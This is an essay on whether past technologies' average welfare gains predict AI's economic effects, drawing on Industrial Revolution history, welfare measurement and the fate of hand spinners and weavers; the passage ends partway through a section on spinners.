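# What the average gains from past technology can and cannot predict about AI

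## The argument from technology's record

People who expect artificial intelligence to make life better often point to the past. Steam engines, electricity and computers all frightened somebody when they were new, and the world that adopted them is now far richer and healthier than it was. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining how technology sustains growth, likes to cite life expectancy. In Kulke's profile *The Optimistic Economist* (2026) Mokyr puts the average lifespan of the 1870s in the upper 30s, against 76 for women and 71 for men today. If earlier technologies did that, the thought goes, AI probably will too. Call this inference the argument from the record. Written out in full, it has four premises:

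1. Past technologies raised average welfare.
2. The higher average meant that most people were better off.
3. The losses along the way were small or short.
4. AI is like those technologies in the ways that matter.

The conclusion is that AI will probably leave people better off.

Hardly anyone who uses the argument states all four premises. They usually state premise 1 and the conclusion, and leave the reader to fill in the rest. Over two centuries, the evidence for premise 1 is about as good as evidence in economic history gets, but a person can accept it and still reject any of the others. A technology could raise the average by making a small group very rich. It could help most people but permanently ruin one trade. And a long run of good results from machines that replaced muscle might be weak evidence about machines that replace thought.

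### The economic terms

Welfare means how well people's lives go, including their health, leisure, safety, work and what they can buy. The average welfare gain from a technology is its total benefit divided by the number of people, regardless of how that benefit is distributed. Economists mostly study income instead, because they have figures for it. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, warned in 1934 that a country's welfare can scarcely be inferred from its national income.

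The real wage is money pay adjusted for prices: if pay doubles while rent and bread double too, the real wage has not moved. Productivity is output per worker. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work, as opposed to the fractions that go to owners of capital (machines, buildings, companies) and of land. Simple arithmetic ties these together:

average real pay per worker = labour share × output per worker

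In an invented example, each worker produces 100 units a year and the labour share is 60 percent, so average pay is 60. New machinery then raises output to 150 per worker while the labour share falls to 45 percent, which brings pay to 67.5. Productivity has grown by half and pay by an eighth, while owners' income has more than doubled, from 40 to 82.5. The calculation is exact only if the prices of what workers buy move in step with the prices of what they make. Premise 1 holds comfortably here, and it is consistent with the labour share falling further.

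Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term refers only to the size of the change, so people can agree that AI will be transformative and still disagree about who will gain.

### The Industrial Revolution in brief

Optimists and pessimists about AI both argue largely from one episode, the British Industrial Revolution. Between the later eighteenth century and the middle of the nineteenth, Britain moved much of its manufacturing from cottages and small workshops into factories with powered machines, led by cotton textiles. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) counts this as the first of three industrial revolutions, with electricity bringing the second from the late nineteenth century and information technology the third from the late twentieth. The dates below for protests, wages and emigration follow a survey, *The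 History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015).

| Years | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1769 | James Watt patents an improved steam engine, and Richard Arkwright a water-powered spinning machine |
| 1785 | Edmund Cartwright patents a power loom |
| To 1815 | Real wages hardly rise, on the historian Charles Feinstein's estimates |
| 1811–16 | Luddite rioters break textile machinery in the Midlands and the North |
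| After 1815 | Factories rapidly wipe out handloom weavers and frame knitters, who worked at home or in small workshops |
| 1821 | David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, changes his mind and concludes that machinery can hurt workers as a class |
| After 1830 | Steam begins to show up in national productivity; until then the industries using it were too small a part of the economy |
| 1830–32 | Farm labourers attack threshing machines in the Captain Swing riots |
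| After 1840 | Emigration to North America becomes a way out for people whose livelihood has gone |
| 1845 | Friedrich Engels publishes his account of working-class life in Manchester |
| Mid-1850s | Real wages stand less than 30 percent above their level in the 1780s, on Feinstein's estimates |
| After about 1850 | Wages rise in line with productivity |

A child who started in a cotton mill at ten in 1785 would have turned 80 in 1855.

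### The popular form

On 13 November 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published a very pure example of the argument, Schlott's *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026). The headline continues, "But History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". The word "tech" here covers both the steam engine and the chatbot, which is premise 4.

Cato had held a book forum eight days earlier on Follett's *The Grim Old Days* (2026). Cato advertised it as an answer to people who doubt that industrialisation made ordinary lives better, based on descriptions of the bloodletting, filth and famine of earlier centuries. This defends premise 2, and does so well over the long run. But comparing a pre-industrial village with a modern city cannot show whether a weaver in 1830 was better off than the same weaver in 1810, which is the comparison premise 3 depends on.

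Ella Dawson gives more of the reasoning in *Who's Afraid of AI?*, an October 2026 article for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group. Dawson borrows an example from Milton and Rose Friedman, that the rich of ancient Greece had little to gain from modern plumbing because servants carried their water, so the benefit went to everyone else. Dawson argues that chatbots likewise offer ordinary people help like that which the wealthy already get from chefs, gardeners and researchers. Dawson answers the worry that AI takes over what people do for themselves by saying that "virtually every invention has outsourced a human activity to a machine", and asks why 38 percent of adults would use chatbots at work if AI were bad for people.

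The plumbing example supports premise 2 by giving a reason why the gains should spread, not just evidence that they once did. But it covers people only as consumers. The power loom could make a handloom weaver poorer even though it let him buy cheaper cotton cloth. The workplace figure is weaker evidence. An employee may use a chatbot because the employer expects it or because colleagues who use one are faster, and neither motive shows that the employee would prefer a world with chatbots to one without them.

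The Washington Examiner's *AI is going to be wonderful* makes the argument in one sentence, saying that past advances "all elevated the human condition for the same reason that AI will". A writer in The Washington Times (2026) is more careful. He or she grants that progress has always brought the disparities of wealth and opportunity that people now fear from AI, and sees no reason to expect anything else this time. That position is at least consistent, since anyone who holds that AI resembles past technology has to expect the losses along with the gains.

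### The scholarly form

The 2015 survey by Mokyr and colleagues is the most useful academic statement of the argument, partly because it includes so much of the case against it. It examines whether the current fear of machines is better founded than earlier fears were.

Mokyr and colleagues are firm that machines did not cause mass unemployment in the Industrial Revolution, and that even the famous machine-breakers had mixed motives. The Luddites of Nottingham complained mainly of low wages and working practices. In Lancashire the machines seem to have been a convenient target in a quarrel with employers. Only the wool-croppers of Yorkshire clearly set out to slow mechanisation. In their account, the factories offered plenty of work, but the work was bad. That also matters for premise 1 if welfare means more than income. They cite a review by the historian Hans-Joachim Voth, who judged that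 workers got the modest wage gains of the years before 1850 by working longer and harder in more dangerous places.

The paper gives two accounts of how long the losses lasted. The decline of the hand trades was "by and large a one-generation affair", but by many estimates labourers' wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. These statements are compatible because the first is about families leaving a dying trade and the second is about pay in general, though an optimist could accurately quote one and a pessimist the other. Neither period seems short, since one generation is the rest of a working life for a weaver of thirty.

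According to the paper, things turned out well because early machines could take over only a limited number of human activities and created demand for people to do the rest: mechanics to repair them, supervisors to run the factories, and accountants for firms larger than any before. New products also created whole new industries, so a weaver's children could become engineers or telegraph operators. The paper acknowledges that this explanation depends on the limits of the machines of that time, which could not reason, compare, compute, read or make snap decisions. If AI and robotics kept improving, future machines would do these things, and so it "seems frighteningly plausible that this time will be different". The paper was published in 2015, and AI systems now do everything on that list, at least some of the time.

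Mokyr and colleagues are still optimistic, for two main reasons. The first is that predictions like this have a poor record. Ricardo was wrong, and so was the American writer Jeremy Rifkin, who in 1995 quoted with approval a forecast that within thirty years as little as 2 percent of the world's labour force could produce everything people demanded. The second is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by each doing what they are relatively best at, even when one of them is better at everything. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense to leave some tasks to people. The principle secures useful work for most people but doesn't guarantee how well it is paid, and Mokyr and colleagues think some workers may need their pay topped up through redistribution.

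Mokyr has since grown more confident. Asked by an interviewer in Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025) whether this time would be different, Mokyr answered "basically: No". Mokyr expects ageing populations to cause a shortage of workers, and expects new jobs as hard to imagine now as video game designer was in 1910. Mokyr's confidence about premise 4 rests on the belief that AI is a tool and "cannot replace human intelligence", as Mokyr told Kulke.

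The argument depends heavily on that belief, which not everyone who studies the question shares. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do the most to defend something like it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they class AI with electricity and the internet as transformative but, in their sense, normal. The Equitable Growth commentary *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a response to the 2015 survey, takes the opposite view that machines used to replace human backs, eyes and hands, and now for the first time are replacing brains.

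### One bad episode as a forecast

Pessimists also cite history, especially Engels' pause, the decades from roughly 1780 to 1840 when British output per worker grew faster than workers' purchasing power. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite it as a reason to study a tax on AI use. They date the pause from 1790 to 1830 and warn that, even if new jobs eventually come, "living standards may still plummet for the average worker for 40 years". Machajewski's newsletter *The Digital Engels' Pause* (2026) goes further and offers to explain why productivity growth "isn't reaching your paycheck", which implies that a new pause has already begun.

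One episode can refute a generalisation, so anyone who thinks that rising productivity lifts pay promptly and automatically has to explain Britain before 1840. But one episode cannot show how likely a repeat is. Irwin and colleagues say they do not treat severe outcomes as inevitable. They do, however, go from saying that wages stagnated to saying that living standards "plummet", a stronger claim that they support with child labour and cholera. Pessimists could also make more use of a second case. Kishtainy notes that real wages in many leading economies have been flat since the late twentieth century despite productivity gains.

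This use of history depends on premise 4 as much as Cato's does. If AI is too unlike the power loom for us to predict the same eventual recovery, we can't predict the same forty bad years either. In Caixin's *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* (2026) ("Will Engels' pause recur?"), the economists Li Jia and Zhang Dandan see a real likeness in the first half of the story, with the owners of scarce computing power and electricity collecting the early returns. But they think the second half may differ. In the standard account, wages recovered because the new machines needed workers to run them, while AI can either assist workers or replace them. On this view, a forecast of forty lean years followed by recovery might be too gloomy or too optimistic, depending on what companies build.

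### Three different conclusions

The claim "AI will probably leave people better off" could mean at least three things. In *The Economics of Technological Change*, Krugman (2026) similarly treats mass unemployment, wages and the concentration of wealth as separate questions, and warns that an overview of the past "can't tell us what will happen next".

The most modest reading is that average income will rise. This needs only premise 1 and a weak form of premise 4, in which AI resembles earlier technologies in raising output. Many people who worry about AI accept this much. Irwin and colleagues, who argue for a tax, cite estimates of AI's gains in world output that range from 1 to 45 percent.

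The claim that most people will gain is bigger, and it needs premise 2 as well as a stronger version of premise 4. AI now has to resemble earlier technologies in how the gains reached people. Most households gained through wages, so AI has to leave employers with a reason to hire. If it doesn't, most people could still gain through taxes and transfers or through very cheap goods, but the record of past wages would no longer be evidence that they will. "Most people" might also mean either most of those alive when the technology arrives or most of their descendants, and the Industrial Revolution is much stronger evidence that the descendants gain.

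The third reading is that nobody will be left much worse off for long. It rests on premises 3 and 4, and no rise in the average, however large, can substitute for premise 3. One ruined trade would refute it as a description of the past, and handloom weaving looks like one. As a forecast for AI, it also depends on how fast the change comes. Mokyr told Marketplace (2025), an American radio programme, that the great technological changes of the past were "relatively slow", and in the Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), said that institutions usually did adapt to new technology, "but slowly". A faster change would give institutions less time to adapt. But the first industrial workers adjusted with very little help from government, and Mokyr and colleagues argue that this transition will require public policy to ease its worst effects. With enough help, the third reading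 might hold for AI even though it failed for the weavers.

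## What an average welfare gain measures and what it hides

The case for premise 1, that past technologies raised average welfare, rests mainly on long-run figures for income, life expectancy and poverty. Income and life expectancy rose greatly and poverty fell greatly, and a critic of the argument from the record has little to gain by denying this. Whether the figures support anything beyond premise 1 depends on how economists construct them and what they average over.

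### Two centuries of gains

Gross domestic product (GDP) per person is the value of everything a country produces in a year divided by its population, and economists use it as a stand-in for average income. In a chapter for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Bolt estimates that world GDP per person rose more than twelvefold, from $1,174 in 1820 to $14,700 in 2016, in 2011 US dollars. In Western Europe, it rose from $2,307 to $38,511. Sub-Saharan Africa was the poorest region in both years, but its GDP per person still more than quadrupled.

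World life expectancy was 32 years in 1900 and 73 in 2023, according to *Life expectancy* by Our World in Data, which compiles long-run statistics. These figures give the age an average baby would reach if that year's death rates never changed. The 1900 figure was low largely because so many small children died, not because adults usually died in their thirties. Our World in Data's *The short history of global living conditions* (2016) estimates that about 43 percent of newborns died before the age of five in 1800, against 4 percent in 2021. But adults came to live longer too, and James Riley's history *Rising life expectancy* describes how the most common age at death moved from infancy to old age.

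Moatsos estimates in *Global extreme poverty* that the share of the world's population living in extreme poverty fell from 76 percent in 1820 to 10 percent in 2018. People count as extremely poor if they cannot afford a tiny place to live, enough decent food to avoid malnutrition, and a little heating. Moatsos priced these basics separately for each country and year. In Britain, the share of people who could not afford them fell from 80 percent in 1820 to 32 percent in 1900 and 2 percent in 1950. The food prices used in the estimates start only in 1924, and Moatsos rates every region's 1820 figure as low quality.

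*Has Extreme Poverty Really Plunged Since the 1980s?* (Hickel, Sullivan and Moatsos, 2025) disputes the World Bank's better-known account, in which extreme poverty fell from 47 percent of humanity in 1981 to around 10 percent now. The Bank counts people living on less than $3 a day, and the paper objects that a single dollar line ignores what basic needs cost in each place. This objection matters for recent decades but hardly affects the two-century comparison, since the estimate for 1820 is 79 percent using an older line of $1.90 a day and 76 percent using the cost of basic needs.

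The number of extremely poor people, unlike the percentage, was almost the same in 2018 (764 million) as in 1820 (757 million), after peaking at 2 billion in 1995. Pessimists can fairly cite this, but the number of people above the poverty line rose from about a quarter of a billion to nearly seven billion, which is hard to count as anything but a success. That progress may have paused. The World Bank's *Poverty* overview counts 811 million people under $3 a day in 2026, down from 2.3 billion in 1990, but the Bank's 2026 report describes progress as at a standstill.

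Optimists can add that inventors kept very little of the gain. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that American businesses outside farming captured about 2.2 percent of the total value of innovation between 1948 and 2001 as Schumpeterian profit, which is what a firm earns above the normal return on its investment because it has something new. Most of the rest reached buyers through lower prices, as rivals copied new products and processes and competed for customers.

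The 2.2 percent figure may be the best single number for premise 2, but it measures less than it seems to. It divides the gains between innovating firms and everybody else, and does not show who in the second group gained, though that group includes ruined handloom weavers. It also excludes normal returns to capital. If machines replace workers and the machines' owners earn only the normal return on them, the owners' share of national income can rise a lot without raising the figure.

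All these gains came alongside new technology, but that does not prove that technology caused them. Schools, trade and stable government also helped. Our World in Data attributes the early improvements in health more to prosperity, public health measures and social change than to medicine. The optimist can fairly reply that people had traded and governed one another for millennia without incomes rising twelvefold. They can add that many of the other causes worked through something people had newly learned to do, such as keeping sewage out of drinking water. Premise 1 is therefore very secure for technology as a whole, though much less secure for any one machine.

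### How economists estimate the gains

To compare incomes across two centuries, historians estimate what a country produced and what it was worth at the time, then remove inflation with a price index. They convert the result to a common currency at purchasing power parities, exchange rates at which a given sum buys the same amount in every country. Almost all figures for years before the 1940s come from historical research of this kind. Bolt grades them from 1, for official statistics, to 4, for estimates from indirect clues. For 1820, no region's estimate is graded better than 3, and five of the eight are graded 4. The estimates also depend on the choice of prices. Carrying 2011 price levels back to 1820 makes Iraq the richest country in the world, which Bolt rejects as implausible. Even if the estimated twelvefold rise is wrong by a wide margin, the true rise could still be enormous.

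The estimates probably understate the gain from new goods, because a price index compares what the same goods cost in two years and can't account for a good that did not exist in the earlier one. Suppose a new antibiotic costs $10 and a dying patient would have paid $10,000 for it. The sale adds $10 to GDP, but the other $9,990 of benefit to the patient isn't counted. In theory, a statistician could assume that before its invention the drug had a price so high that nobody would have bought it, and then record an immense fall in price. But the statistician would have to guess that earlier price, and official statistics mostly miss the gain. Nathan Rothschild, perhaps the richest man in the world, died of an infected abscess in 1836, and no adjustment for inflation would show that a modern clerk with access to antibiotics is better off in that respect.

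DeLong (2017), in *Rethinking Productivity Growth*, calculates that people today are on average about 20 times richer than people in the long agrarian age, with $30 a day against $1.50. DeLong gets that ratio by imagining that all the world's output goes to the kinds of goods that people on $1.50 a day consume. Hardly anyone with $30 a day would want twenty times as much coarse grain. They buy medicine, electric light and telephones instead, presumably because they prefer them, so the real gain is larger than twentyfold.

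In *How Does Technological Progress Impact Work?*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts tries to include longer lives and shorter working hours in British growth figures. He values an extra hour of leisure at the wage, and an avoided death at the value of a statistical life, which economists typically infer from the extra pay people want for dangerous work. GDP per person grew by 1.0 percent a year between 1870 and 1913. Lower mortality adds 1.8 percentage points and leisure adds 0.1, for a total of 2.9 percent. Over 43 years, growth of 1.0 percent makes people about one and a half times as well off, while 2.9 percent makes them about 3.4 times as well off. The result depends heavily on the value given to a life, but halving that value would still leave total growth at twice the growth in GDP per person.

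GDP also leaves out new harms. It includes the cloth a factory makes but doesn't subtract the harm from its smoke. Income figures can therefore understate the welfare gain over a century and still overstate it for a particular town in 1840.

### Averaging over people, time and technologies

A single number for the gain from technology averages over people, over time, over technologies and over aspects of life. The most familiar of these is the average over people. Rijpma, writing in the same OECD volume as Bolt, warns that country averages miss some, and occasionally most, of the distribution of well-being. World averages miss more. Between 1820 and 1950 average world income nearly tripled, from $1,174 to $3,351. In South and Southeast Asia it fell from $929 in 1820 to $850 in 1870, then rose to $1,070 by 1950. Moatsos estimates that 65 percent of Indians lived in extreme poverty in 1820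 and 61 percent in 1950. The early estimates for the region are poor, and historians disagree about how far colonial rule, population growth and competition from British machines were to blame. But someone in Calcutta in 1950 could have accepted premise 1 and still asked when it would apply to India. It eventually did, and by 2018 the Indian poverty rate had fallen to 9 percent.

An average gain over a long period hides how much the benefits differed between generations. The extreme poverty rate in Britain was 80 percent in 1820 and still 78 percent in 1840, and then fell fast. A labourer who was twenty in 1820 and died at forty-five saw almost none of the improvement, though his great-grandchildren saw a great deal of it. Worldwide, the extreme poverty rate did not fall below 50 percent until 1955, nearly two centuries after Watt's patent.

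The gains also differ greatly from one technology to another. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.014 of a percentage point a year to the growth of output per worker in Britain between 1760 and 1830, and 0.30 of a point between 1830 and 1870. Crafts's estimate for computers and telecommunications in the United States between 1995 and 2004 is 1.50 points a year, about a hundred times as much as steam in its first seventy years. In the argument from the record, "technology" includes steam and computers, as well as vaccines, asbestos and leaded petrol.

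The average gain from past technology also includes the cotton gin. Eli Whitney's 1793 machine separated cotton fibre from seed and helped supply Lancashire's mills with cheap cotton. It also made slave plantations profitable across much of the American South, where the number of enslaved people grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. Cheap cotton benefited millions of buyers, and a historian adding up national income would count that as a gain, but few people would say this settles whether the gin made the world of 1850 better.

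For a forecast, the spread of results matters as much as the average. Suppose that nine of ten hypothetical technologies each raise welfare by 20 units and the tenth lowers it by 80. The average is a gain of 10, so "technology raises welfare on average" is true, but someone facing an eleventh technology would still want to know whether it resembled the harmful one. The historical record also can't include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write about it.

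### Health in the industrial towns

Averaging over aspects of life means letting a gain in one, usually income, make up for a loss in another. The British towns of the Industrial Revolution are the best-documented case. Wages there were higher than in the countryside and lives were shorter. Crafts reproduces these estimates of life expectancy at birth by the historical demographer Robert Woods:

| Place | 1811–20 | 1861–70 |
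|---|---|---|
| London | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Large towns | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Small towns | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| Countryside | 43.3 | 46.5 |
| England and Wales | 41.1 | 41.2 |

A child born in a large town in the 1860s could expect to live 13.5 fewer years than one born in the countryside, up from a gap of 10.8 years half a century earlier. These figures are life expectancies at birth, so a man who moved to Manchester at twenty-five did not lose 13.5 years of his own life. Much of the loss fell on any children he had there.

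Life expectancy rose in every kind of place, but the national figure in the bottom row barely changed in fifty years because people were moving from the healthy places to the unhealthy ones. Manchester's population, for example, grew from 75,000 in 1801 to 351,000 in 1871. The national average therefore hides both the improvement within each kind of place and the harm to health from moving to a less healthy one.

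Contemporaries knew about the gap. In 1842 the sanitary reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that even poor country people outlived better-off townspeople (CityLab, 2018). He compared average ages at death, which exaggerates the difference, because a fast-growing town full of young families has many early deaths even if its death rates are ordinary. Woods's figures do not have this fault, and the gap in them is still large.

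*Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020) points out that towns were deadlier before factories, so high death rates in factory towns do not show that factories made towns deadly. In mid-eighteenth-century London, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies died in their first year. By 1850, even Liverpool and Manchester had infant death rates no higher than those of small market towns a hundred years earlier. Towns became much healthier after about 1750, partly through inoculation and then vaccination against smallpox. National life expectancy rose until about 1820 despite rapid urban growth, then stalled until the 1870s.

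Historians still argue about the worst years, the 1830s and 1840s. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney put life expectancy in the largest towns at only 29 or 30 in those decades, and saw a crisis in the fast-growing industrial cities. Davenport objects that their figure for the 1830s comes from Glasgow alone, and the one for the 1840s from Liverpool and Manchester. She agrees that more children aged one to four died in this period, but finds the same rise in rural areas and outside Britain, at about the time scarlet fever became more lethal. Szreter and Mooney contested this, and Davenport answered in *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends*. Her objection weakens the claim that industrial growth caused a sudden collapse in health. It doesn't change the difference between town and country, or the fact that output per person rose for half a century while national life expectancy did not.

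Average height is a second check on income figures. Adults are shorter if they were hungry or often ill as children, so a fall in average height suggests that childhood nutrition or health got worse. Military records appear to show such falls in the United States, Britain, Sweden and the Habsburg lands while their economies were growing. Economic historians call this the industrialisation puzzle.

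The evidence is weaker than it once seemed. Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz, in *Sample-selection biases and the “industrialization puzzle”*, reviewed more than 150 studies and found that the declines appear mainly in unrepresentative samples. Bodenhorn and colleagues note elsewhere that all four of those places filled their armies with volunteers. When civilian jobs improve, men with good prospects stay out of the army, and if those men tend to be taller, recruits will get shorter even though the population does not.

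In the United States, at least, some of the decline in height seems to be real. In *Sample Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, Zimran linked soldiers to census records to estimate which men enlisted, then corrected for that selection. The correction changed the shape of the trend, as the critics would expect, but left a net fall of 0.64 inches among men born between 1832 and 1860. Until someone makes a similar correction for Britain that historians accept, British heights are weaker evidence than British death rates.

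### The compensation test

Almost every large change helps some people and hurts others. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge such changes without comparing one person's happiness with another's. A change passes their compensation test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do.

The test is useful for ruling projects out. If a project fails it, even perfect redistribution could not make everyone better off, and there is little economic case for the project. Power weaving very probably passed, yet Parliament never compensated the handloom weavers for their losses. The test did not require compensation, because it compares the size of the gains with the size of the losses and does not measure who ends up with the money.

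Compensating the losers in practice is harder than the test assumes. Someone has to identify them, and they may be scattered or may not know why they lost their jobs. Taxes on the winners can discourage some of the activity that produced the gains. The winners may live in another country or may not be born yet, so a weaver in 1830 could not have collected from them. Money is also poor compensation for some losses, such as a child's death in a crowded town.

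### One average gain, two outcomes

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy, such as those that Irwin and colleagues cite, are usually forecasts of total or average output. An invented example shows how much such a number leaves open. Start with 100 people who each have an income of 100. A new technology raises their mean income by 15 percent, in one of two ways:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
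| Winners | 90 people gain 20% | 40 people gain 82.5% |
| Losers | 10 people lose 30% | 60 people lose 30% |
| Change in mean income | +15% | +15% |
| Change for the person in the middle | +20% | −30% |
| Cost to each winner of repaying the losers | 3.3, out of a gain of 20 | 45, out of a gain of 82.5 |
| Equal gain for everyone, logarithmic utility | +13.7% | +2.7% |
| Equal gain for everyone, relative risk aversion of 3 | +9.8% | −13.8% |

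Both cases pass the compensation test with the same surplus of 1,500. In A, repaying the losers would take a sixth of the winners' gains. In B, it would take more than half, and the winners are a minority with strong reason to resist, though the losers could outvote them.

The last two rows show the percentage change that, if it were the same for everyone, would be worth as much as the actual, unequal result. To calculate it, one has to choose a utility function, which is a rule for how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone who already has more money.

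With logarithmic utility, a given percentage change in income matters equally to everyone. Going from $10,000 to $20,000 is worth as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person with twice the income. If g is the equal gain, case A gives

ln(1 + g) = 0.9 × ln(1.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.7) = 0.128

so g is 13.7 percent, only a little below the mean. In B the same sum comes to 0.027, and most of the 15 percent has gone.

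Relative risk aversion measures how fast the value of extra income falls as income rises. Logarithmic utility has a value of 1. At 3, a dollar is worth only an eighth as much to someone with twice the income, and the calculation for case A becomes

1 / (1 + g)² = 0.9 / 1.2² + 0.1 / 0.7² = 0.829

which makes g 9.8 percent. For B the right-hand side is 1.345, and g is −13.8 percent. The technology has raised mean income by 15 percent and done as much harm as a pay cut of nearly 14 percent for everyone.

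Someone who had logarithmic utility (a risk aversion of 1) and didn't know which of the 100 people they would be would barely prefer case B to no technology at all. Someone with a risk aversion of 3 would rather take a guaranteed cut of 13 percent than face case B. Economists use values across this range and have not agreed on one. A value of 3 is demanding, because it implies that among people who start out equal, no gain to one person, however large, could outweigh a 30 percent loss to another. But case B stops being a gain at a much lower value, about 1.25, while case A remains a gain until about 6.3.

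The example assumes that everyone starts with the same income, but the people affected by a real technology don't. With logarithmic utility, this doesn't change the last rows of the table, because only percentage changes count. But it matters a great deal with a risk aversion of 3. A technology that took 30 percent from well-paid lawyers and programmers would then do less harm than one that took 30 percent from cleaners, even though the lawyers and programmers would lose more money.

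## Workers whose trades were destroyed

The two main steps in making cloth are spinning, which twists loose wool, flax or cotton into yarn, and weaving, which crosses the yarn on a loom. In Britain machines took over spinning from about 1770 and began to take over weaving in the early 1800s. Both hand trades collapsed while the country as a whole grew richer. The collapse of handloom weaving became famous. Hand spinners outnumbered the weavers by nearly three to one, but almost all were women and children working at home, and until recently economic historians mostly overlooked them.

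### Hand spinning around 1770

In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 *Past & Present* article on the spinners, the economic historian Benjamin Schneider estimates that spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 percent of the British population. That was probably more than any other work outside farming. Spinning needed so many people because it was slow. A single weaver could use up the yarn of as many as ten spinners, according to the economic historian Burnette.

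Nobody counted spinners at the time, so historians estimate their number from the amount of fibre Britain used and the amount one person could spin. They usually assumed a pound of yarn a day. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, searched sources such as workhouse records and merchants' accounts and concluded that two and a half pounds a week was more realistic. If spinners were that slow, it took more of them to make the same amount of yarn. An earlier calculation by Schneider put their number at between 1.18 and 1.38 million in the 1770s. His figure of 700,000 is cautious by comparison. Part-time work probably explains some of the difference, since a count of everyone who did any spinning is much larger than a count of full-time jobs.

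Usually a merchant sent fibre out to women's homes, collected the yarn and paid by the pound. Thomas Griggs, an Essex cloth manufacturer of the 1740s and 1750s, had about 400 spinners in 22 parishes. The women spun most when the farms had no work for them, so spinning brought in money when a labourer's family had least. The pay was poor, partly because spinners had few employers to choose from, and those employers knew one another. In Suffolk the yarn makers who employed spinners met once a year to fix the rate.

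Humphries and Schneider collected more than 2,500 records and estimates of spinners' pay. These are their averages, with the cost of living set at a modest but respectable standard for one adult:

| Decade | Pay per day (pence) | As % of the cost of living | As % of a man's casual day wage | Number of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750s | 3.68 | 120 | 34 | 703 |
| 1770s | 4.47 | 120 | 36 | 60 |
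| 1780s | 3.21 | 88 | 24 | 201 |
| 1790s | 3.92 | 85 | 25 | 228 |
| 1800s | 3.66 | 74 | 18 | 77 |
| 1810s | 3.37 | 52 | 15 | 8 |

In the 1770s, a wife who spun every working day could add a little over a third to her husband's wage from casual labour. By the 1800s, a wife who still had spinning to do could add less than a fifth. The last row is based on only eight records and could easily be inaccurate, but the earlier rows already show a substantial decline.

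Robert Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, thinks by contrast that spinners' wages were high and rising before 1770, and that this made spinning machines worth inventing. Elsewhere he has put their pay in the early 1770s as high as 12 pence a day. Humphries and Schneider reply that such figures come from pamphleteers with a cause to promote and from travellers who reported what a "brisk" girl could earn. Account books are better evidence of what spinners typically earned, so the lower figures seem more likely to be right. If Allen is right, though, the families had more to lose. He and Schneider agree about the result, which Allen describes as the first large-scale unemployment caused by new technology.

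### What 1,563 parishes reported

The first spinning machines were hand-powered, but water wheels and then steam engines soon drove later ones. Cotton spinning was mechanised first because cotton was the easiest fibre to spin by machine, and wool and flax followed. Between 1760 and 1830, output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold. A pamphlet from about 1794, reproduced by Fordham University, complained that 20 girls now did the work of 2,000 women and children, which was probably an exaggeration at the time. Workers smashed some of the machines in the 1770s. A 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines, and Schneider thinks this may be the earliest proposal for a tax on automation.

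Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources that mention whether women could find work and of what kind. Three of them cover many places at once. Around 1770 the farming writer Arthur Young toured England and described local conditions as he went. Women could find work nearly everywhere, and Young reported spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information. In 1797 Frederick Eden published a survey of the poor that covered fewer places, and only a handful of them had little work or seasonal work. Then, before Parliament rewrote the Poor Law (the system of parish relief) in 1834, a royal commission sent questions to parishes across the country. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied:

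- 34 percent had little or irregular work for women
- 19 percent had seasonal work, and some of these are also in the 34 percent
- 14 percent had no work for women at all

Depending on the overlap, between about half and two-thirds of the parishes were short of work for women in one way or another.

Young and the commission covered different sets of places, which alone could make their results differ, so Schneider also compared only the places that appear in both. In Young's time, more than 40 percent of these had spinning, and just one had little or irregular work. By the 1830s, none reported spinning, half had little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth had seasonal work.

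This method can't produce an unemployment rate. Each parish counts once, whether it has two hundred people or twenty thousand, and "little work" might describe a village with a few idle widows or one where most women had nothing to do. The people who replied were explaining local poverty to a commission, which may have encouraged gloomy answers. Cutbacks on farms are another possible cause, since grain farms were reducing labour in the same decades, and comparing the same places at two dates can't separate the loss of farm work from the loss of spinning. The best evidence that the loss of spinning mattered is that a number of parishes mentioned it without being asked. The journalist William Cobbett, who rode through the Cotswolds in the 1820s, mentioned it too, and blamed the decay of one village partly on machinery. The blanket makers of Witney used to send wool to such villages for spinning,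 but had stopped.

As a rough check, the 1851 census shows that factory spinning employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider concludes that about 7.5 percent of the population would have had to find something else to do. Because the population had more than doubled since 1770, the fall in spinning work is steeper as a share of the population than in number of workers. Britain had about 21 million people in 1851, so factory spinning employed at most 210,000 people, fewer than 105,000 of them women and girls. By either measure, the factories replaced only a small part of the lost work.

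### Why spinners did not move to the factories

A hand spinner who got a factory job probably earned more. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) puts factory pay in the 1790s at about twice what hand spinners had averaged over the century. The hours and conditions were worse, but many women with no income would presumably have accepted them.

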